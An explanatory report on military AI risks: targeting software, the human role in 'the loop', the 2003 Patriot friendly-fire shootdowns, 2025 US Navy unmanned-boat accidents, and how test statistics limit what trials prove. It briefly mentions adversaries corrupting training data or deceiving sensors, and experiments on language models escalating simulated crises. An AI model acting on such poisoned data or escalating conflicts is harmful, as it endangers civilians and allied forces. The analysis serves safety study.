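# The risks of using artificial intelligence in armed forces

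## What military AI is and the kinds of risk it brings

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by armed forces, both in weapons and in the headquarters, intelligence offices and depots that support them. An AI-enabled system is a military system in which software that learned from data, or that reasons over it, does part of the sensing, judging or acting. In the late 1980s the United States developed DART, a program for planning the transport of troops and supplies. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a Harvard study group, describes DART's use in the 1990s as the US military's first significant use of AI. The paper also cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023.

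### The main uses

Air defence has the longest record among weapons. Since the 1980s, more than 40 states have deployed close-in weapon systems, which are guns on warships that can detect and destroy incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves. That figure comes from *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. In drones and unmanned boats, software steers, avoids obstacles, keeps several craft in formation and sometimes recognises a target.

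Target finding means searching images and signals for things worth attacking. The US defence department began Project Maven in 2017 to classify objects in surveillance data using neural networks. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is the US military's targeting and intelligence platform, and NATO acquired the system in 2025. Intelligence analysis overlaps with target finding but is broader. Software transcribes intercepted radio traffic, or lays commercial satellite images over classified reports, as Ukraine did before its long-range strikes around Kherson. Planning software forecasts repairs, runs war games and matches weapons to targets.

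The newest military AI systems are assistants built on language models, which are AI models trained on text. They answer questions, summarise documents and can direct other software. For instance, researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science used a model released by Meta to build ChatBIT, an assistant for gathering and processing intelligence. Much other military AI is used for office work, such as checking recruits' medical records. GC REAIM found no AI system in regular use for decisions to start or end a war as of September 2025.

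### Autonomous weapons, decision support and "the loop"

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area, detects radar emissions and dives on their source. A decision support system only gathers information and proposes targets or plans, which people then approve or reject.

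Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons in that a person makes the final decision, but this difference can be small in practice. The same image-recognition model can run in a drone's guidance computer or propose targets to an analyst. If the analyst accepts every proposal, the system is still formally decision support, but the outcome is close to what an autonomous weapon would have produced.

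Three phrases describe a person's role in a weapon's attacks. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only after someone approves that particular attack. With a human "on the loop", the system attacks by itself, as a ship's gun does in automatic mode, while a supervisor watches and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene after activation, or that nobody is watching. These phrases are useful but leave out most of what matters, since a person in the loop may have only twenty seconds and no information beyond what is on the screen. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND Europe for the British government, accepts that the debate about the loop is important, especially for lethal force, but calls for equal attention to how people and machines work together on a given task, including the weaknesses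 of both. Human control is a wider idea, meaning people's ability to understand, limit and stop a use of force. There is disagreement about how much of it the law or morality requires.

### The steps of a strike

Before an armed force attacks a target, such as a rocket-launcher truck parked near a village, it has to find the target, identify it, check the identification, and approve the strike. Afterwards, it assesses the result. Soldiers call this sequence the targeting cycle or, less formally, the kill chain, and they can use software at every step.

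Drones, satellites and radio receivers collect more data than analysts can look at, so software picks out possible targets. To identify a truck, for example, a classifier compares its shape with thousands of labelled images and gives a score, and other programs may link it to a known unit or to a phone. Checking a target is slower. People look for a second source, consult lists of protected sites and estimate who else is nearby, though software can also make that estimate. The commander who approves the strike may see a ranked list with a weapon already matched to each target. Singapore's armed forces are introducing a command system that matches weapons to targets in this way. During the attack, software guides the missile and may pick up the target again in the last seconds. Software then compares images from before and after the strike, and the result is added to the files used to find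 later targets.

With an autonomous weapon, checking and approval happen before the target is found. Before launch, a commander decides where to release the weapon, for how long and against what class of object. The weapon then finds and identifies the actual target itself.

An early mistake can pass through all the later steps, and such mistakes are common when software searches for something rare. Suppose that software scans 10,000 trucks, 50 of which carry launchers. It catches 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other trucks. The analysts then receive 45 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones, known as false positives. About two in three alerts are wrong, although the manufacturer could truthfully claim 99 per cent accuracy. The analysts have to catch these mistakes, but GC REAIM warns that a first machine estimate, of expected casualties for example, can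 skew the human judgements that follow even when new data contradict it.

### Four families of risk

Operational risk is the danger that a system fails, or that people misuse it, so that a force hits the wrong target, misses the intended one or harms its own side. Ethical risk is the danger that people die because they matched a pattern, without any human having weighed the decision to kill them. Legal risk is the danger that AI leads a force to break the law of war, or blurs responsibility so much that nobody is held accountable for the breach and victims get no redress. Strategic risk is the danger that fast systems, or fear of a rival's systems, help to start a war between states or make one worse. A single event can involve all four kinds of risk.

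*AI and International Security* (2023), a classification by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, separates three sources of operational failure. The first is the technology itself. Its best-known weakness is brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those a system was built or trained for. For example, a classifier trained on desert images may do badly in snow. The second source is an enemy who corrupts the training data or deceives the sensors. The third is the way people work with the machine, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which gets worse under stress and time pressure. Test and evaluation, the trials by which an armed force establishes what a system does and how often it fails, can expose some of these problems in advance.

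The ethical objection is that leaving a life-and-death decision to a machine offends human dignity, even when the machine picks a lawful target. A common reply is that artillery shells and mines also kill without regard for their victims as individuals, and that frightened or vengeful soldiers make poor moral judges. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI brings something wholly new, but it is weaker where software, unlike a shell, selects particular people.

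International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict whatever technology is used. Three of its duties come up often in discussions of legal risk.

- Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. The truck with the launcher is one; a farmer's truck of the same make is not.
- Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the launcher stands beside a full clinic, a commander may have to leave it alone, although it is a lawful target.
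- Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take beforehand to spare civilians: getting a second source, waiting until the truck has driven on, choosing a smaller warhead.

Software can help with parts of this, such as counting the people near a building. The commander still has to judge how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on one launcher, because no dataset determines that.

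The strategic risks of military AI concern escalation and strategic stability. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first or engage in an arms race. AI could increase or reduce these risks. Faster processing of warning data might give leaders more time to think, as GC REAIM notes. But faster operations on both sides might take that time away and make a rival's intentions harder to read.

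### Why armed forces adopt it anyway

Speed is the oldest reason for armed forces to use AI. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 15 kilometres away leaves a ship fifty seconds to respond, which is too little for a chain of human decisions. Scale is another reason, because there are now more sensors than people can watch. Jamming has become a third in Ukraine, where each side tries to block the radio links and satellite navigation that the other's drones rely on. A drone that can recognise its surroundings needs neither. GC REAIM cites Ukrainian reconnaissance drones that locate enemy positions without satellite navigation, and a Russian drone that can find a target after losing contact with its operator.

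Unmanned craft also expose fewer troops to danger. Mishra and colleagues argue that unmanned boats let the US Navy reach into contested waters without increasing the danger to sailors, but they add that autonomous weapons create new ways for conflicts to escalate unintentionally.

The most contested claim is that AI makes attacks more precise. Mishra and colleagues support it by pointing to systems that pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. The existence of such systems does not show that they save lives in practice, and GC REAIM found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. The commission goes further and asserts that evidence reveals repeated failures to meet legal obligations, including the misclassification of civilians, but its support is thin, consisting of a 2021 essay on accountability and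 a worldwide review of AI policies.

Governments also see a danger in falling behind. Vladimir Putin has said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, Xi Jinping has called for self-reliance in all core AI technologies, and Donald Trump has promised to do whatever it takes for the United States to lead. In a foreword published by the UK Ministry of Defence (2022), the defence secretary justified modernisation by "persistent global competition". Black and colleagues argue that responsible conduct includes adopting military AI fast enough to deter and defeat an aggressor who uses it. The argument is serious, since a decisive weapon would still exist if one army refused it. But secrecy makes a rival's progress hard to verify, and every rival can reason the same way. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, counts the resulting race for advanced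 AI among the risks to peace.

### How two surveys sort the risks

In the RAND Europe study, Black and colleagues examine who gains and who loses power. They cover effects within a country, on its society, economy, defence organisation and military capability, and effects on the international system. They group these effects by type of actor (superpowers, middle powers, small states, non-state groups) and by type of contest, from alliance-building to nuclear war. Their gravest concerns include faked information that misleads commanders in a crisis, new means of attack for non-state groups, and the linked effects of AI on the balance between attack and defence, on escalation and on nuclear deterrence. They also include the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Black and colleagues completed the work in four weeks,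 interviewed more than 50 people, and describe the study as a basis for further research.

GC REAIM uses the applicable law to distinguish three contexts: international peace and security, armed conflict, and uses beyond armed conflict such as policing and border control. Within armed conflict, it asks whether the risk falls on the warring parties, on commanders and combatants, or on civilians. Questions of responsibility arise in all three contexts. The commission also ranks the uses of AI by how far they differ from civilian ones, how much harm a failure could do, how heavily they depend on machine learning, and how easily a fault spreads to other systems. Command and communications, intelligence gathering, weapons, and cyber and information operations rank highest.

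A mistaken strike on a school clearly falls under the commission's category of civilians in armed conflict. It barely fits into RAND Europe's scheme, because the British government had asked about risks at the strategic level. A fake video that panics a government ranks near the top of RAND Europe's list but is a lesser theme in the commission's. Both rankings are based on expert judgement, not on how often systems fail.

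### What the nine cases show

Single cases cannot provide those counts either, but they can show how a failure happens. The evidence about the events of 2026 is often weak, because much of it comes from unnamed officials or from one side in a war.

The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 show an operational failure in a system with people at the controls. The US Navy's trials of unmanned boats show what can go wrong, and what testing can reveal, before a system faces an enemy. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, is an example of an autonomous weapon in a real war, and raises the question of how much outsiders can establish about what its software did. In Gaza, software marked people as potential targets and others carried out the attacks, so that case raises the question of how much protection human approval provides. The strike on a school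 in Minab, in southern Iran, is relevant to how an error gets through the steps of a strike and who can be held responsible afterwards.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, shows what happens when a supplier wants limits on use that its military customer rejects. Two cases concern escalation. The first is a set of experiments on how language models behave when put in charge of simulated crises. The second is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, in which an officer doubted a computer when a wrong decision could have led to nuclear war. The last case is the negotiation in Geneva over autonomous weapons, which shows how far states can agree on rules for them. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus.

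## Patriot missiles that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot, a ground-based system for destroying aircraft and missiles that the Army first fielded in 1984. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, 50 miles south of Baghdad, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had listed American Patriots among his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

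A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew sits. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies whatever the radar detects, and an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires at anything that meets the criteria for a threat unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes automatic mode as close to all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote it. He traces automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was far less to mistake for a target.

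Patriot classified objects using fixed rules written by engineers, not machine learning. The rules were based on how an object moved and whether it answered an identification signal. The failures of 2003 are still relevant to newer systems because the crew, much like an analyst using an image classifier today, had little time to judge a symbol on a screen and could not see how the computer had arrived at it. Hawley also calls Patriot's rules brittle, a weakness they share with trained software. Patriot was easier to investigate than a neural network would be, because its rules were written down and investigators could identify which were too broad.

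### One minute over Kuwait

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry into the loss, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the jet, which was starting its descent. The jet's track matched the computer's stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. The crew's screen then showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

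The battery also interrogated the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but it received no reply. Either of two IFF modes could have identified the Tornado. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, but the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Patriot's rules counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so these two unrelated failures made the system more likely to classify the Tornado as one.

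The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The jet was some 16 miles away, according to a British press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of accidents involving AI and automation. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The crew fired, and the missile struck the jet at 17,938 feet, killing both men instantly. The Board found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

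Anyone else was unlikely to correct the crew, because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without the wider air picture, although a person still decided to fire.

The Board named eight contributory factors, which involved the software, the crew's training, the aircraft and the planning of the air campaign. Its clearest finding about the software was that the missile criteria were very broad, because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence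 on a misclassified friendly aircraft, and that flight routes took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

US Central Command put more emphasis on the aircraft's role in the accident. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and that the command's investigators found the crew had acted within existing procedures. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch, as the Board agreed. But the procedures also need changing if a crew can follow them and still shoot down an ally whose transponder has failed.

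### The order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, crews left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard failed eleven days later.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, in which a ready launcher fires at once on a track that the computer has classified as a threat. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a missile that destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. There was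 no ballistic missile ahead, and the seeker locked on to White's jet.

The official account is shorter and puts more of the blame on the soldiers. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a military investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary gave no reason for the misidentification. According to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, the summary appeared more than 20 months after White's death, and his father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

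An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley rejects this as hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. His account explains more than the official one, and his work on the Army's later review gave him unusual access, but it is one man's account, published fourteen years afterwards. An article from The Register, also in the AI Incident Database, provides some independent support for the phantom missile. It quotes a CBS report in which Patriot operators saw false targets labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. The article also describes how a US F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had targeted him, mistook it for an Iraqi radar and fired a missile at a Patriot battery.

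### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defence secretary, set up a task force on Patriot's record in the war. Its full report is secret, but a summary is public. The task force judged Patriot a substantial success at missile defence. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the task force counted eight successes and a probable ninth.

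However, very few of the objects the batteries could detect were hostile. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and about 60 Patriot units were in the field. The task force estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could lead to a shootdown.

If each of 60 units had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have led to two or three mistaken engagements. That rate is invented, since the summary gives none, and real errors come in clusters, because a broken transponder stays broken as the aircraft passes every battery on its route. But this rough calculation shows how a system can be right almost every time and still shoot down friendly aircraft. Trials might miss the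 problem, because at that rate a test in which one battery watched a thousand friendly flights would almost certainly show no errors. The record looks much worse as a share of engagements, since Patriot engaged eleven targets in the war and two of those engagements destroyed friendly aircraft.

The task force found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships also shared far less information than people tended to assume. Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq did not involve one. The task force called for safe return corridors for aircraft, repairs to Mode 4, and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

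### Why watching is harder than doing

Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. Hawley argues that people supervise automatic systems poorly, and that the Army had made its own crews worse at it.

An operator who works by hand is busy with each track and keeps a current picture of the sky, while someone supervising an automated system mostly waits. Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, described the supervisor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When an alarm comes, the supervisor has to work out what is happening before judging whether the computer is right. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to do all of this and decide whether to fire.

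Operators also lose skill when they seldom run a system by hand. They become slower to notice that something is wrong and slower to take over, a problem also seen in pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls. Simulators help only to a limited extent, because the extreme situations in which someone must step in are the hardest to train for. Hawley therefore thinks that automation often requires more training than manual operation, since a supervisor has to understand how the algorithms work to recognise when they are failing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead reduced the experience of Patriot crews and the time spent training them, and much of the training consisted of rote drills.

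The Gulf War also left the Army with too much confidence in the Patriot's automatic mode. Crews had used it in combat for the first time, against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army praised it highly afterwards. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft that the Army did not act on. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, and he recalls a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He concedes that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error a system will lead to much better than how many there will be or when they will happen.

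US rules have long required "positive human control" over such weapons. Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and that in practice it can mean little more than a person sitting at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He would still keep the automatic mode, because a crew that checked each missile could not keep up if many ballistic missiles arrived together. The crew must be able to tell a mass attack, when it has to trust the computer quickly, from a night full of friendly traffic, when it should doubt the computer.

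### Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The US Navy runs a similar system, Aegis, on different principles. Aegis is the combat system on Navy warships that guides missiles against air threats. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared it with Patriot. Crews can set either system to leave identification to them, to identify tracks automatically, to propose targets, or to fire unless someone intervenes. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning.

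Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine and training can build automation bias into an organisation or help to limit it. They also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified track. If so, requiring human approval did not prevent those engagements.

In July 1988 the Navy's USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft that was descending. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that favouring human judgement is not safe either, especially under extreme stress. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, puts less of the blame on crews. It uses both the Vincennes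 and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to such accidents.

A handful of accidents in different wars cannot show which service's approach is safer. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. Under the same passage, a crew that is short of time and receives no correct IFF reply must assume that the contact is an enemy. A Navy crew that followed this instruction might well have fired on the Tornado too.

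### What changed after 2003

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA who had briefed the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot, is more hopeful in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) that armed forces can manage such faults. He argues that they can test a system, certify it only for settings in which it can tell targets apart, and adapt plans, rules and training to its weaknesses. He cites the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, which caused fewer civilian casualties after it changed its guidance and planning so that soldiers had to make fewer decisions under pressure. People misidentify targets too, he adds, so perfection is the wrong standard for a machine. Lewis says that air defence software can already distinguish some targets by the way they move, but Patriot misclassified the Tornado partly by that method. However, the Board wanted narrower criteria for Iraq, which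 are the kind of limit he has in mind.

The record after 2003 supports him only in part. After the second shootdown, the Air Force adopted the quickest fix, which was to bar Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more in that war. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

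The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations. According to Hawley, the US Army accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight to the decision to engage, and changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and to show trainees how to question the computer's classification. But it did not lengthen the training substantially, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

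The equipment changed more slowly. In 2005 the task force asked for new displays and expected a successor system, MEADS, to replace Patriot by about 2015. Around 2018 Defense News reported that Patriot's maker was still updating the look of the system's visual controls for the first time in decades. On information sharing, Colonel Tony Behrens, who has commanded Patriot units, writes in an undated paper that the US services still struggle to make their air defences work together.

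This slowness fits an argument in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the US advocacy group ARI. ARI argues that brittleness is a design problem rather than an operator problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It therefore wants certification before the government awards a contract. Hawley reaches a similar view from inside the Army. He writes that Pentagon programmes set detailed requirements at the start and leave most of the serious evaluation until the design is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to revise it.

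## Unmanned boats in US Navy trials and the testing of military AI

In the summer of 2025 the US Navy was testing small unmanned boats off California while companies were still developing the software that steers them. These trials came at a much earlier stage of development than the Army evaluations Hawley criticises. Two of them ended in accidents, but neither caused a serious injury.

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones and the software to control them. Military leaders hoped that swarms of drones could hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. Reuters, which revealed the second accident in August 2025, contrasted the American boats with Ukraine's sea drones. The Ukrainian craft cost close to $250,000 each, and people steer most of them by remote control. The American ones can cost up to a few million dollars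 each, because the Navy wants them to move in swarms without human command.

### The support boat that capsized

On 23 June, support boats were towing unmanned craft out of Channel Islands Harbor for a trial. One craft started its engine, overtook the boat in front and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy said a preliminary investigation pointed to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". A spokesperson did not respond when asked whether a person or a technical fault caused the command.

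The journalist Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage that the blog Isegoria (2026) reproduced. The craft was a GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), a 16-foot boat from BlackSea Technologies, and it ran control software from the defence contractor L3Harris. As a precaution, crews towed the boats with their engines in neutral and autonomy mode off until they were well out to sea. But an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. In that mode the boat had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, and this one was tied to a towboat. It sped off, swung from side to side in front of the towboat and capsized it. Then it turned back and accelerated towards the wreck, for reasons that Manson says remain unclear, until another captain put his vessel in the way. The towboat's captain had no way to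 take control of the drone.

The 80-metre rule was presumably meant to prevent collisions, but it probably helped cause this accident because the tethered boat could not get clear of the towboat however hard its engine ran.

Safety investigators blamed the operator's slip, and L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee. The slip could cause the accident because the system's designers had allowed one message from the dock to remove the lock while a person sat a towline's length away. Similarly, a routine order to ready the launchers had set off a Patriot missile in 2003. After the boat accident, engineers changed the design by adding a physical button that blocks such commands and making the boats display their current mode prominently.

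### The collision in July

A few weeks later, one boat stalled during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous craft. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash, which two of its sources verified. From the footage, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) tentatively identified the stalled boat as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the moving one as a GARC. Neither outlet could explain why the moving boat failed to steer round the stalled one.

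An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Manson's account of the June accident is consistent with this explanation. Communication is a likely weak point because one company builds the boat and another writes the software that steers it. Even if each product passes its own tests, the two can fail when combined.

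The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson described the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach", and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Two people told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. Reuters also described turmoil in the Navy unit that buys such boats, including the dismissal of its head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith. The Navy had removed him in May, before either accident, after its inspector general upheld a complaint against him.

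The Pentagon's reply has some merit, since armed forces hold trials to find faults while they are easy to fix. Within a year both models were carrying out attacks. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that US Central Command sent three Corsairs to strike the Bandar Abbas naval base in Iran, the first American use of sea drones in combat. On 17 July 2026 a Navy unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into a decommissioned assault ship off Hawaii. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) adds that the Corsair used at Bandar Abbas was not under Navy control. Neither article makes clear how much of the steering the software did, so the attacks are weak evidence that the autonomy problems are solved.

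Trial and error also works best for faults that everyone can see, such as a capsized boat. If an image classifier misses one launcher in ten, nobody will notice unless someone measures its errors.

### Severity, probability and software control

Engineers on US military programmes are supposed to identify hazards before an accident happens, using *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety. For each hazard they judge how severe an accident could be and how probable it is, and the two judgements together give a level of risk. A catastrophic accident is one that could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A negligible one causes no lost working day and costs less than $100,000. The probabilities below are the standard's suggested values for the whole service life of one item, such as a boat.

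| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

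A runaway boat next to a crewed one could kill somebody, so the hazard counts as catastrophic. Who could accept the risk before the June trial would have depended on the hazard's probability, which nobody had measured. If engineers had rated the probability as occasional, the risk would have been High, and only the service's top acquisition official could have accepted it. If they had rated it as remote, the risk would have been Serious, and a less senior official could have accepted it.

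The standard also ranks designing the hazard out as the best remedy, followed by safety devices, then warnings, then procedures and training. Keeping autonomy off until the boats were out at sea was a procedure, with a software lock as a backup. The new button is a safety device and the mode display is a warning, so both rank above the procedure.

Software is hard to fit into this table. Engineers can measure how fast a metal part wears out, but a programming error takes effect whenever certain conditions arise, and nobody may know what those are. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's statement that reliability parameters for software "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Engineers therefore rate software by its degree of control over the hazard instead of by probability. Slides from the industry association NDIA list the five categories: autonomous,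 semi-autonomous, redundant fault-tolerant, influential, and no safety impact.

Severity and control determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum work engineers must do. Autonomous software that could cause a catastrophe has an index of 1. Engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If they skip any of this, they must record the risk as High.

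The scheme is poorly suited to decision-support software. Software that only gives an operator information would probably count as influential, and even for a catastrophic hazard its index would be 3, which does not require analysis of the detailed design or code. That makes sense if the operator checks the information independently, but an analyst who accepts nearly every proposal gives the software much more control than the category assumes. Reading the code also reveals less about a neural network than about Patriot's written rules, so more of the evidence has to come from testing.

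### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Armed forces use two main kinds of test. Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specification. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as a test range allows. Either kind can produce a long run of trials without a failure, and a simple calculation shows what such a run proves.

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a failure-free run, testers set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. For large *n* the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper limit of the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a failure-free run of that length would happen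 less than one time in twenty.

After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 10 per cent, and after 300 it could be as high as 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 300 days of testing at ten trials a day. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, the figure used above to illustrate Patriot's errors, would take three million trials without a failure.

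Most weapons cannot be tested that many times, and the calculation also assumes that the trials resemble battle. Suppose that a boat's software fails once in 1,000 attempts in the conditions on the range, but once in ten in conditions not found there, such as heavy spray or a harbour full of fishing boats. If 5 per cent of real missions involve those harder conditions, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 170. The 3,000 clean trials would not reveal this, because they measured only how the software performs on the range.

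In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, told the news site Defense One about an experimental target-recognition program that had learned from one sensor's oblique views of a single missile. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from a different sensor, looking almost straight down, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. Its confidence scores indicated 90 per cent accuracy, so an operator who relied on them would have had no warning of the errors.

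The assumption that trials are independent is also weak, because a thousand runs across the same calm bay are closer to one test repeated many times than to a thousand separate tests. Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. The GARC capsized the towboat before the planned test at sea had begun, so a tally of autonomous runs in open water would have missed the most dangerous event of the month.

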